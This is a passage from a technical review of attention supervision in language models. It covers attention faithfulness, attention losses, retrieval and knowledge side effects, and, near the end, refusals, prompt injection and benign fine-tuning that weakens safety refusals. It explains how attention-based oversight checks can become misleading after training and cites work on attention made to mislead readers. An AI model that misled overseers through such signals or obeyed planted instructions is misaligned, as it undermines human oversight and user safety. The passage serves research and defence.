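Researchers had argued about this gap before most of them worked with large language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small recurrent networks with one attention layer. People often highlighted the words with the most attention as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if this were right, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

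Attention did not consistently match each word's effect on the prediction, and changing the attention did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews from IMDB, the rank correlation between attention and the effect of removing each word was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, most of the attention was on the word "waste". When the researchers moved it to "was" without changing the rest of the network, the prediction stayed the same. Randomly shuffling the attention weights also made little difference in many cases.

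Attention agreed more closely with other measures of importance in simpler networks. On IMDB, its correlation with a gradient-based measure was about 0.65 for an encoder that processed each word separately, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent network. Jain and Wallace suggest that the recurrent network is harder to interpret because its vector for each word also contains information about the surrounding words. They acknowledge that the other measures aren't a ground truth either, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

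Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each example, independently of the network that computes them, so no single trained model had produced the alternative weights. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. On a set of news articles, a model that spread its attention evenly had an F1 of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention.

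Whole models can, to a large extent, be trained to make the same predictions as an original model with attention as different as possible. One such model scored 0.905 on IMDB, about the same as the original, although its attention differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. But when a simpler network that sees each word in isolation was given the original's attention weights, it scored 0.905, while with the alternative weights it scored only 0.700, worse than with even weights (0.863). The original attention had therefore picked out words that were informative in themselves.

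Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. They concede that their alternative models should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful account. This concession matters more for attention supervision than the rest of the dispute, because those models show that an extra training objective can change attention a lot with little effect on the predictions. Doing so may be harder in question answering, where they note that shuffling attention changed the results more.

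### Reading attention in larger models

Later work has made the question more specific, since a large model has many heads and some are much better guides than others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave each head a coefficient and scored a source, such as a sentence in the prompt, by

score = Σ coefficient × attention to the source

where the sum runs over all heads. They learned the coefficients from removals. For each of 2,000 training examples, they blocked random halves of the tokens 32 times and measured how the probability of the model's response changed.

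On new texts, the method predicted the effect of removing a source about as well as running dozens of removals on each text. It worked even for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average over heads did quite badly. In one example, the model had to find a player's shortest field goal in a match report. One head attended to the distances of all three field goals, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Attention weights can therefore be good evidence of what a model uses, if someone has first tested which heads to trust.

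In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small models while they were running, without any training. At short range, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters didn't improve significantly. OPT-1.3B got slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters got worse, but that result comes from two runs, and the largest drop came with the smallest increase in attention scores, which suggests noise.

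Inserting new commas at clause boundaries helped some of the models. Dangal and Shakya explain that a new comma gives the model another position where it can compute and store information, while extra attention to an old comma only lets it reread what is already there. Their results are weak evidence about attention supervision, though. The average weight on these tokens rose only from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014, the tokens weren't evidence for anything, and the rest of the network had no chance to adapt.

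### Training on human marks

When a model trains with an attention loss, the rest of the network can adapt, so attention might come to reflect what the model uses or might only look right. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) reports one result of each kind.

A recurrent network had to judge the relation between two things named in a sentence. "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive" describes socialized medicine as harmful to Medicare, and annotators marked the word "hurt". After ordinary training, the network's attention was on "Medicare". Training with an attention loss, the KL divergence from a target spread evenly over the marked words, moved it to "hurt".

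To test whether the model uses the words it attends to, the researchers masked each word in turn and found the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. They then ranked the words by attention and counted how many a reader would have to check to reach that word. If attention is faithful, the count is close to 1. The table gives the counts for a dataset of sentences about one thing helping or harming another.

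| Examples with marked words in training | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.46 | 8.71 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 3.24 |
| All | 2.02 | 2.68 |

Accuracy at telling help from harm also rose, from 80.4% to 88.7%. Before the attention training, the words ranked above the most influential one held 78% of the attention, compared with an expected 50% for a random ranking, so the attention was systematically misplaced. The network was probably already using "hurt", since a recurrent network's vector for "Medicare" also carries information about the words next to it. If so, the training made the network use "hurt" directly, in a way a reader can follow, instead of through the vectors of nearby words.

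On the second dataset, news sentences about people's opinions, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7%. People who compared the two versions' attention preferred the trained one in 34.7% of cases and the untrained one in 18.0%, with no preference in the rest. But a reader of the trained attention would have had to check 17 words on average to find the most influential one, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, which is worse than random. The training had made attention more convincing to people without making it a good guide to what the model used. (Zhong and colleagues give no matching count for the untrained version, so the training may have helped somewhat.)

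The researchers suspect that the labels explain why results differed between the two datasets. In the first dataset, the marked phrases averaged less than two words, so they nearly always identified the word that mattered. In the second, they averaged more than four and included words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". A target that spreads attention evenly across a phrase still trains the model to attend to those words. This explanation fits the general problem with labels that cover too much, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and nobody tested it by shortening the marked phrases in the second.

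### Removing the evidence from an image

*Attend to Evidence*, which supervised one layer's attention to marked image regions, also tests whether a modern model uses what it has been taught to attend to. After training, the researchers took 1,000 new examples with marked evidence and interfered with them in two ways.

First they masked the evidence in the image. As a control, they masked another region of the same size and shape. Then they left the image unchanged and suppressed attention from the response to the evidence, at the supervised layer only, and spread the removed attention over the rest of the image. As a control for this, they suppressed an equal amount of attention to other regions. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

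| Condition | Trained on answers only | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Evidence masked | 19.6 | 10.9 |
| Other region masked | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| Question without the image | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Attention to evidence suppressed | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Attention to other regions suppressed | 77.6 | 80.5 |

The matched controls matter because any damage to an image or a layer can lower accuracy. Masking the evidence lowered the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone by 53.8 points more than masking another region did. With the attention loss, this difference rose to 65.2 points, mostly because accuracy was lower when the evidence was masked. Without the evidence, the model trained on answers alone still scored 7 points higher with the rest of the image than with the question by itself, perhaps by guessing from the surroundings, but the model trained with the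 attention loss scored no higher.

The suppression test suggests that the benefit of the attention loss comes from the supervised layer itself. In the model trained on answers alone, suppressing attention to the evidence lowered the score by 2.8 points more than suppressing attention to other regions. In the model trained with the attention loss, the difference was 6.1 points. That model normally led the answer-only model by 3.3 points. It still led by 2.9 points with attention to other regions suppressed, but fell 0.4 points behind with attention to the evidence suppressed.

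*Attend to Evidence* therefore gives good reason to think that training attention can make a model use the evidence more. But most of the information still reached the answer by other routes. Masking the evidence lowered the trained model's score by 71.4 points, while suppressing attention to it at one layer lowered the score by only 7.9. Other layers could still attend to the evidence, and earlier layers may already have copied it to other positions. The researchers warn against treating the supervised layer as a complete causal account. The test examples had the same kind of marked evidence as the training data, so the result may not hold for images where the evidence is spread out or hard to enclose in a box.

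The model's written reasoning changed too. The researchers took examples that both models had answered correctly and asked GPT-5.4-mini to compare the reasoning, without telling it which model had written which. It preferred the reasoning from the model trained with the attention loss in 83.3% of cases and the other model's in 5.2%. The judge was shown the marked evidence, so it may have favoured responses that mention the marked regions, whether or not the answer depended on them.

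### Better answers from nearly the same attention

A model can also get much better at using documents while its attention hardly changes. Molfese, Hardalov and colleagues (*Exploring Fine-Tuning for In-Context Retrieval*, 2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions from long collections of passages. They used reinforcement learning with five different rewards, all based on what the model wrote rather than on its attention.

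They then ranked the documents in each prompt by the total attention they received and scored the ranking with NDCG@10. NDCG@10 measures how high the relevant documents rank within the top ten, and a perfect score is 100. The answer scores are averages over three question-answering sets.

| What the training rewarded | Answers | Attention ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 69.6 | 83.4 |
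| Correct answer | 80.3 | 83.7 |
| Answer and document numbers | 77.2 | 83.7 |
| Answer, numbers and copied text | 70.2 | 83.9 |
| Answer, numbers and quotations | 72.9 | 84.1 |
| Answer and sound reasoning | 78.6 | 83.6 |

Rewarding correct answers alone raised the answer score by 10.7 points and the attention ranking by 0.3. The model with the best ranking had one of the smaller gains in answer score. Across the six models, the correlation between the two scores was −0.09, effectively zero.

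Molfese and colleagues conclude that the original model already attended to the right documents, and that training made it better at using them and ignoring the rest. Another of their results supports this. When they told the original model which documents were relevant, its answers rose only to 76.2, less than from training on correct answers. Finding the documents was therefore only part of its problem. (Part of the gain from training could also come from learning what kind of answer the test expects.)

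A correlation over six models can't rule out a moderate link in either direction, especially when the rankings all fall within 0.7 points of each other. The ranking also uses total attention, which can hide changes in the few heads that matter most. But the researchers got a similar result when they ran the models on other long-document tasks with a compression method that keeps only the most-attended tokens. The average score fell by 5.7 points for the original model and 5.5 for the one trained on correct answers, so the training hadn't noticeably concentrated the information the model needs into the tokens it attends to most.

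The experiment shows that a model can get much better at using documents without the improvement showing in its attention. It can't show that attention supervision changes only attention and not use, because these models were trained without an attention loss. It also suggests that a model has little to gain from an attention loss if it already ranks the right documents near the top. Llama-3.1-8B, which MuDAF improved so much, may have had more trouble finding them.

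### Attention as evidence after training

People who oversee a model might use attention as a check. If the model attends to the contract clause it cites, they may trust the citation more. This check is less reliable the more often the model attends to a clause without using it, and training on attention can change how often that happens.

Suppose that before any attention training, a model attends strongly to a passage in 90% of the cases where it uses the passage and in 30% of the cases where it doesn't. If it uses the passage half the time, strong attention raises the probability of use from 50% to

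0.90/(0.90 + 0.30) = 75%

Now suppose an attention loss raises the two rates to 98% and 90%. Strong attention then implies a probability of use of

0.98/(0.98 + 0.90) = 52%

After the training, the attention looks better but is almost worthless as evidence that the model uses a passage. Before, the model had learned to attend to passages only because that helped it predict text. Now it also attends to them because the loss rewarded it for doing so. Weak attention is still informative in this example, since it implies only a 17% probability that the model uses the passage, but it has become rare.

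The rates don't have to change in this way. If training also makes the model use the passage more often, strong attention can remain a good sign that the model is using it, as in Zhong and colleagues' first dataset. But in their second dataset, people found the trained attention more convincing even though it was a poor guide to the model's reasons. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that attention can be made to mislead the people who read it.

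The same problem affects warning signs based on attention. Before adding its attention loss, *Attend to Evidence* studied a model trained only on answers and found that it hallucinated more often the further its attention was from the marked evidence. A developer could use that distance to flag doubtful answers. But the attention loss trains the model to reduce that distance, so the developer would have to measure again whether a small distance still means that an answer is sound. The coefficients that Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned for each head would need the same check after attention training, because they describe the model as it was when the removals were made.

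Keeping some heads out of the loss and monitoring only those would give partial protection at best, since training one head also changes others through the layers they share. Removing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes is a stronger test, because a model can't pass it just by attending to the right place. Like labelling by removal, it requires extra runs of the model and handles repeated facts poorly.

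## What happens to the model's other abilities

People who use a model to read documents will probably also ask it to write code, do arithmetic and hold conversations. Training on documents may change these abilities as a side effect. Comparing the trained model with the model before training shows the total change. To see how much of that change comes from the attention loss, researchers can compare the trained model with a copy that had output-only fine-tuning on the same data.

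The two comparisons can point in opposite directions. After Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning, the method in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Llama3 8B scored 1.7 points lower on other tasks than before, while output-only fine-tuning cost it 4.3 points:

−1.7 = −4.3 + 2.6

Here −4.3 is the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, and +2.6 is the difference made by using the attention loss instead. A developer deciding whether to train with the attention loss at all needs the sum, −1.7, while one choosing between the two training methods needs the +2.6.

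### What papers on attention supervision test

Most papers on attention supervision test only the skill they train, or something close to it.

| Method | Broadest test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| MuDAF | Other questions about documents | Output-only fine-tuning |
| Causal Attention Tuning | Other school-level questions, mostly arithmetic | Output-only fine-tuning |
| *Attend to Evidence* | 11 image benchmarks, including geometry and logic puzzles | The same training without the attention loss |
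| Arib and colleagues | Competition mathematics, the skill they trained | The model before training and output-only training |
| Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning | Other classification tasks in nearly the same format | The model before training and output-only fine-tuning |

None of these tests covers coding or open conversation, so the lack of reported damage to those abilities is weak evidence that they were unharmed. Ma and Okazaki tested a broad range of abilities and found no large declines, but their training did not use an attention loss.

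A strong attention loss can even weaken the skill it is meant to improve. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026), which trains a search model with an extra loss that aligns its attention with the evidence, reports that giving this loss more weight made the model slightly worse at putting the right passages at the very top of its results, although it made little difference to how many it found in the top 50. In Arib and colleagues' work, mathematics scores also fell when λ was too high. Neither result concerns other abilities, but if a large λ can hurt the trained skill, it could plausibly hurt skills that the training data don't cover.

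The best evidence on broad abilities comes from neighbouring work, which changed attention for other reasons or without an attention loss.

### An attention loss that leaked into the main model

The Chinese company MiniMax built a model that can handle a million tokens by having each position attend to only a few of them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small selector that chooses 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each position and group of heads, so the main attention covers at most 2,048 tokens, however long the text is.

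The next-token loss can't train the selector directly, because a block is either in or out and small changes in the selector's scores usually make no difference. The team therefore gave the selector an attention loss of its own:

KL(main attention ‖ selector's attention)

The target is the main model's attention over the chosen tokens, averaged over a group of heads. The loss should train the selector to favor the blocks the main model attends to most.

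In early experiments, this loss also changed the main model. The selector computes its queries and keys from the same vectors that the main attention uses, so the gradient flowed back through those vectors into the layers that produce them. The effects appeared during pretraining of a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active for each token. With a large λ, the gradient sometimes spiked, and the next-token loss diverged within a few hundred steps. With a smaller λ, training was stable, but scores on standard short-text benchmarks gradually declined.

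The remedy was to block the gradient at the selector's input, so that the attention loss trained only the selector's query and key matrices. Training then stayed stable at values of λ that had previously made it diverge. According to the paper's text, the block removed the decline on short texts, but according to the graph's caption, it only reduced it.

Both versions trained a selector with the same loss and differed only in whether the gradient could reach the rest of the model. This comparison therefore isolates the side effect better than a comparison with the untrained model or an output-only control would.

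Lai and colleagues think the main model lowered the loss by simplifying its own attention, making it easier for the selector to imitate. That is possible, but their graphs for this experiment show losses, gradients and benchmark scores, not whether the main attention became simpler. As the paper defines the loss, the gradient treats the main attention as a fixed target, so training would not directly reward simplifying it. The damage could instead have come from the shared vectors, which now had to suit the selector as well as the rest of the model.

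The final models all used the block and had 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. The table compares them with a model that has ordinary full attention. Each was trained on 3 trillion tokens in total, and the converted model switched to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
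| Reasoning (BBH) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| Retrieval in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

Training with the loss from the start caused no broad decline. The converted model scored 2.5 points lower than the full-attention model in mathematics and 3.1 lower on this coding test, but slightly higher on two other coding tests. These models also differ in how many tokens they attend to, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the attention loss.

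The selector's target comes from the model, so the model could in principle make it easier to match. It can't do this with relevance labels, which stay the same whatever the model does. If Lai and colleagues are right about the cause, that particular failure can't happen when a model is trained on relevance labels.

The gradient can still reach the layers below a supervised head. A trainer could stop the gradient at the head's input, but that wouldn't make the head as separate as MiniMax's selector. The selector only decides which blocks the main attention can use, whereas a head adds its output to the model's vectors, where all later layers can use it. Supervising attention with and without stopping the gradient, then testing both models on coding and general knowledge, would show how much of any damage comes from changes to the earlier layers.

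*AttnComp* goes further and moves the supervised attention into a separate component that filters documents before a language model reads them. The component starts with copies of selected attention heads. Training on relevance labels updates only the layer containing these copies, about 0.5% of the parameters, and the layers below stay frozen. As with INTRA, the labels can affect an answer only by changing which text the language model reads.

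### Reasoning text that damaged retrieval

Ordinary fine-tuning can also damage attention, even without an attention loss. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, 2026) studied hybrid models, in which only a few layers use softmax attention. The other layers use linear attention, which needs less compute because it compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. This summary loses details, so the model depends heavily on its few softmax layers to find an exact fact far back in the text.

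The researchers fine-tuned these models on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, using only the next-token loss. They then hid a fact in a long text and asked the models to retrieve it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for HypeNet-9B, the largest model tested.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact, 32,000 tokens | 64.2 | 89.0 | 92.6 |
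| Hidden fact, 64,000 tokens | 95.8 | 64.2 | 100.0 |
| Hidden fact, 128,000 tokens | 72.4 | 17.4 | 44.0 |
| Hidden fact, 256,000 tokens | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| Harder hidden fact, 256,000 tokens | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 17.6 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Over the whole of fine-tuning, the model's accuracy in mathematics more than doubled, while retrieval at 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. Retrieval improved at 32,000 tokens, so a developer who tested only at that length would have missed the decline. The decline was smaller in HypeNet-5B, which fell from 93.4% to 83.6% on the same test at 256,000 tokens.

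Zhou and colleagues trace the loss to the training signal that the attention scores receive. For the next-token loss, the gradient on the score of an earlier token s is

aₛ G·(vₛ − v̄)

where aₛ is the token's attention weight, vₛ its value vector, v̄ the weighted average of all the value vectors, and G the gradient at the head's output. A distant token gets little signal if it has little weight, or if its value doesn't help to predict the next word. In a worked solution, each step follows mostly from the one before, so the useful tokens tend to be close. Training adjusts the query and key matrices to suit nearby tokens, and nothing maintains the model's ability to find distant ones.

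The paper also states a theorem that the average size of this gradient falls exponentially with distance. The proof has a gap, because it bounds the average gradient, in which positive and negative values can cancel, and treats the result as a bound on the average size. The measurements are more convincing. In HypeNet-2B, the size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially with distance. In the most affected layer of HypeNet-5B, 25 of the 32 heads attended to closer tokens after fine-tuning.

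Tokens recur over a typical range of about 172 tokens in the worked solutions, compared with 115 in ordinary prose. This fits the explanation less neatly, because it means the solutions aren't simply more local than other text. Zhou and colleagues argue that the harm comes from the gradient reinforcing shorter distances than those over which the text is related.

Their repair requires no training. It copies the query and key matrices of the softmax layers from the model before fine-tuning and keeps everything else as it is. The heads then choose where to attend with their old matrices, while the rest of the model keeps what it learned about mathematics. In HypeNet-2B, the researchers also tried some alternatives, with these results for the hidden fact at 128,000 tokens:

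| HypeNet-2B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 48.4% |
| Old queries and keys restored | 83.2% |
| Old values restored | 36.6% |
| Queries and keys frozen during fine-tuning | 76.4% |

Restoring the queries and keys recovered most of the loss, while restoring the values made it worse. This is good evidence that changes in the query and key matrices caused most of the damage in this setting. They can't explain all of the damage in every model, since the repair brought HypeNet-9B back only to 19.6% at 256,000 tokens. The repair also lowered that model's scores by about 2 points on MATH500 and 3 on GSM8K, so some of the changes to the queries and keys had been useful.

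The repair isn't an option after attention supervision, since restoring the old query and key matrices would undo much of the training.

Freezing them, as in the last row of the table, resembles an idea in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026). That paper compares training only the value matrices with training the whole model, both on questions without worked examples. On a new task with seven worked examples in the prompt, the model with only its value matrices trained scored 47.76%, and the fully trained model scored 46.57%. The difference is too small to draw a conclusion from, and the paper calls it supportive but not conclusive.

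The type of training text strongly affected retrieval. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned HypeNet-9B on general instructions and answers, retrieval at 256,000 tokens rose from 67.2% to 78.4%. When they used reasoning text instead, the model's coding improved but retrieval fell to 22.4%. An output-only control is therefore not a neutral baseline. If ordinary training on a dataset badly damages retrieval, an attention loss on the same data could look protective even if the model still retrieves worse than it did before training.

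An attention loss might protect a model's ability to retrieve distant information. The next-token gradient is proportional to a token's attention weight, so it is tiny for distant evidence that gets little attention. The attention loss's cross-entropy gradient is largest for labelled evidence that gets little attention from the head. But labels that always mark nearby text could make a head worse at finding distant evidence. No one has tested any of this directly yet. Ordinary transformers may be less fragile than hybrids because all their layers use softmax attention.

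### Relying on the text instead of memory

A model can keep all its knowledge and skills after training and still behave differently when the text it is given is wrong. Training on passages that always contain the right answer does little to discourage a model from relying on incorrect ones.

In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions on law, health, economics and psychology. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the ordinary output loss. In one version, each question came after eight one-sentence passages, written by another model, that supported the right answer. Other versions used eight passages on a different subject, or no passages.

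They then tested the models on new questions with supporting passages, with passages that pointed to a wrong answer, and with no passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four subjects.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained without passages | Trained with unrelated passages | Trained with relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, supporting passages | 82.2 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 87.8 |
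| 4B, misleading passages | 34.6 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 22.3 |
| 4B, no passages | 50.0 | 55.8 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| 14B, supporting passages | 85.4 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 89.8 |
| 14B, misleading passages | 36.9 | 43.4 | 43.0 | 28.5 |
| 14B, no passages | 63.5 | 64.1 | 64.7 | 58.4 |

Training with relevant passages made both models do better when given supporting passages, but also made them much easier to mislead. This holds whether we compare them with the same models before training or with versions trained without passages. When tested without passages, the choice of comparison matters. The 4-billion-parameter model did 6.7 points worse than the version trained without passages but only 0.9 points worse than before training, so most of the gap came from the other version improving. The 14-billion-parameter model did lose ability, scoring 5.1 points lower than before training.

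Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether the models trained with passages did worse simply because the test questions had no text before them. With eight unrelated passages added at test time, the models' accuracy stayed within about half a point of what it was with no passages, so the unfamiliar format doesn't explain the drop.

The researchers' explanation is that a model can lower its loss by reading the answer in the passages or by storing the knowledge in its parameters. When the passages make reading easy, training puts less pressure on the model to store anything. They compared the gradients in the attention layers with those in the feed-forward layers, which many researchers associate with stored facts. Training with relevant passages shifted the balance of gradients towards the attention layers in all 20 combinations of model and subject.

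Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model with relevant passages made layers 4 to 16 attend more to the passages than training without them did. This held in all four subjects, and the other models showed the same pattern, strongest in the middle layers. The measurement used only the head in each layer that attended most to the passages, so it provides little information about typical heads.

More attention to the passages doesn't prove that attention caused the greater reliance, so the researchers also trained only one part of the model at a time, always with relevant passages. In the 4-billion-parameter model, training only the attention layers gave these results relative to training only the feed-forward layers:

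| Test | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supporting passages | +2.2 points |
| Misleading passages | −12.0 points |
| No passages | −2.9 points |

Two smaller models changed in the same directions, though their differences without passages weren't statistically significant. Changes confined to attention can therefore make a model depend more on the text it is given. This is the paper's most relevant result for attention supervision, but the training used the output loss, and a loss on the attention weights might have a weaker or stronger effect.

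Uzunoglu and colleagues found a related pattern in pretraining. They trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on the same number of tokens but cut the texts into windows of different lengths. Accuracy on questions without supporting text peaked with windows of about 2,048 tokens and fell as the windows grew to 32,768. For the two smallest models, they also built long windows out of unrelated 512-token pieces. With these windows, the models' ability to predict text hardly changed with window length, which suggests that useful text from far back in the window caused both the early gains and the later decline.

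Longer training texts don't always make a model worse on short tasks. In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a long-context version of Llama-3-8B on five datasets, two with short texts and three with long ones. On nine short tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and common sense, the models trained on short texts averaged 53.4 and 57.5, and those trained on long texts averaged between 57.8 and 58.3. They conclude that long texts help, but length may not be the main reason for the difference, because the two short-text models differ by 4 points, while the better of them is at most 0.8 points behind the long-text models.

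Zheng and colleagues also swapped the attention modules of two of these models. One was trained on UltraChat, a set of short conversations, and the other on ChatQA2, which has long texts. Giving the UltraChat model the other's attention modules raised its arithmetic accuracy from 54.7% to 67.8%, close to the ChatQA2 model's 68.8%. Changes in attention can evidently affect quite different tasks, in this case for the better.

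The same two models performed very differently when the prompt contained a false statement. For example, they might be told that Shijiazhuang is a new city in the USA and then asked whether it is in China. The UltraChat model gave the true answer 99.8% of the time, and the ChatQA2 model only 50%. The ChatQA2 model was slightly better than the UltraChat model at naming capital cities when the prompt contained nothing false, so its lower score wasn't due to a loss of geographical knowledge.

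Zheng and colleagues describe this as overconfidence in the text. That reading is uncertain because the score of 50% is what guessing would give on yes-or-no questions, whereas a model that always believed the false statement should get nearly all of them wrong. The prompt also introduces the statement as new knowledge that the model should know, so accepting it isn't clearly a mistake. A model that preferred its memory would be worse for someone asking about a revised contract. The study compares fine-tuned models only with each other, so it can't show how far either model moved from its starting point. The datasets also differ in content as well as length, so the result can't show how much of the difference comes from length.

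Mixing the two datasets produced intermediate behaviour. An equal mixture gave the best results in arithmetic, while ChatQA2 alone remained best on MMLU. A trainer who uses relevance labels could likewise include questions without passages, or with passages that don't help. Similarly, *AttnComp* trains attention to go to the instruction when none of the documents is relevant, so the model doesn't have to attend to the least irrelevant one. This doesn't help with a passage that is on the right subject but false. If the trainer labels such a passage as relevant, the attention loss will reward attending to it, and the model has to learn from the output loss when not to rely on its content.

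## What happens to refusals and to whose instructions are followed

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a robbery. The model also learns to obey the system instruction, which an application's developer puts before the user's messages. To do either, the model needs information from the request or the instruction at the end of the prompt, where it starts its answer. Only attention can carry that information there, so training that changes attention could change both behaviours.

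Since a head's attention weights sum to 1, training that increases attention to a labelled passage could reduce attention to a rule in the system instruction. The passage may also contain a planted instruction (prompt injection), such as a line on a web page telling the model to recommend a certain product. An attention loss that covers the whole passage would raise attention to that line as well as to the facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that training on relevant passages made models easier to mislead with false statements, and it might also make them more likely to follow planted instructions.

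All this is a hypothesis. It is plausible partly because every chat prompt ends with the same markers, so a change that training makes at that position is likely to carry over to prompts without documents. But attention heads that the loss isn't applied to may still carry the rule to the answer. The choice of loss also matters, because cross-entropy penalises attention to the system instruction, which has a target of 0, whereas MuDAF's contrastive loss only compares passages with each other.

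Nobody seems to have measured a model's refusals before and after attention supervision. Liu and colleagues started MuDAF from the version of Llama-3.1-8B without Meta's chat training, so their results could hardly have shown a loss of refusals. The available evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning and from work on attention heads.

Some attention heads affect refusals. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads in reasoning models that suppress refusals, and switching off as few as 3% of these heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that some of the same heads carry information about both refusals and hallucinations, so training a model to hallucinate less can also make it refuse less. Attention supervision may carry the same risk, because it often aims to tie answers more closely to documents. *Safety Alignment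 Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) tries to make refusals depend on more heads by randomly dropping half of the heads during safety training.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals even when the training doesn't use an attention loss. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models harmful requests and had another model judge whether each answer was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, with MMLU scores for comparison.

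| Training | Llama-3.1 8B, unsafe | Llama, MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B, unsafe | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all parameters | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| 5,000 examples, all parameters | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| 100 examples, adapters | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, adapters | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

Extra safety training didn't prevent the damage. Versions of Llama trained on 256 or about 10,000 further refusals gave no unsafe answers at first, but after training on 100 Alpaca examples, 85.7% and 59.6% of their answers were unsafe, respectively.

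Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals are much more fragile than other abilities. The difference is clear in Qwen but less so in Llama, which lost almost 14 points on MMLU after training on 100 examples. After 5,000, it scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Training all the parameters seems to have damaged other abilities as well as refusals. Training adapters instead on 100 examples did not harm refusals in either model.

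The researchers' explanation is that a fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request but no longer turns this into a refusal. They call this last step, from the internal state to the refusal, routing. To find where it changes, they computed the following for each weight matrix, over 100 harmful requests:

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢ′

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to request i. The largest eigenvalue of F, called sharpness in the paper, measures how sensitive refusals are to the most damaging small change in that weight matrix. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last feed-forward layer and fell in the middle layers. In a model trained on science questions, sharpness measured on correct answers to those questions rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer.

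Some of that increase in sharpness may reflect the weaker refusals. When a refusal is almost certain, its gradient is close to 0. If the probability of its first word falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the gradient on that word's score rises from 0.01 to 0.10, and its square rises a hundredfold. But this wouldn't explain why sharpness increased only in the last layers.

Guo and colleagues also copied the internal state at the start of the answer from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. That result is almost guaranteed, because after the last layer the model only converts the state into word probabilities. Copying the state after earlier layers restored less, which is better evidence that the last layers matter. But the state combines the outputs of attention and feed-forward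 layers, so the test can't separate their effects.

The damage was easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% in models trained on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough for models trained on 5,000. Making one version of Llama begin its answers with "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% without further training. The quick repair suggests the models could still recognise harm. The apology result is weaker evidence, because a model that has begun to apologise will tend to go on refusing.

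The paper therefore places the main change in the late feed-forward layers. It gives no separate figures for the attention matrices, so it doesn't rule out a role for them.

### Training only the attention matrices

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. They put adapters only on the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads. In 66 of the 120 runs, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

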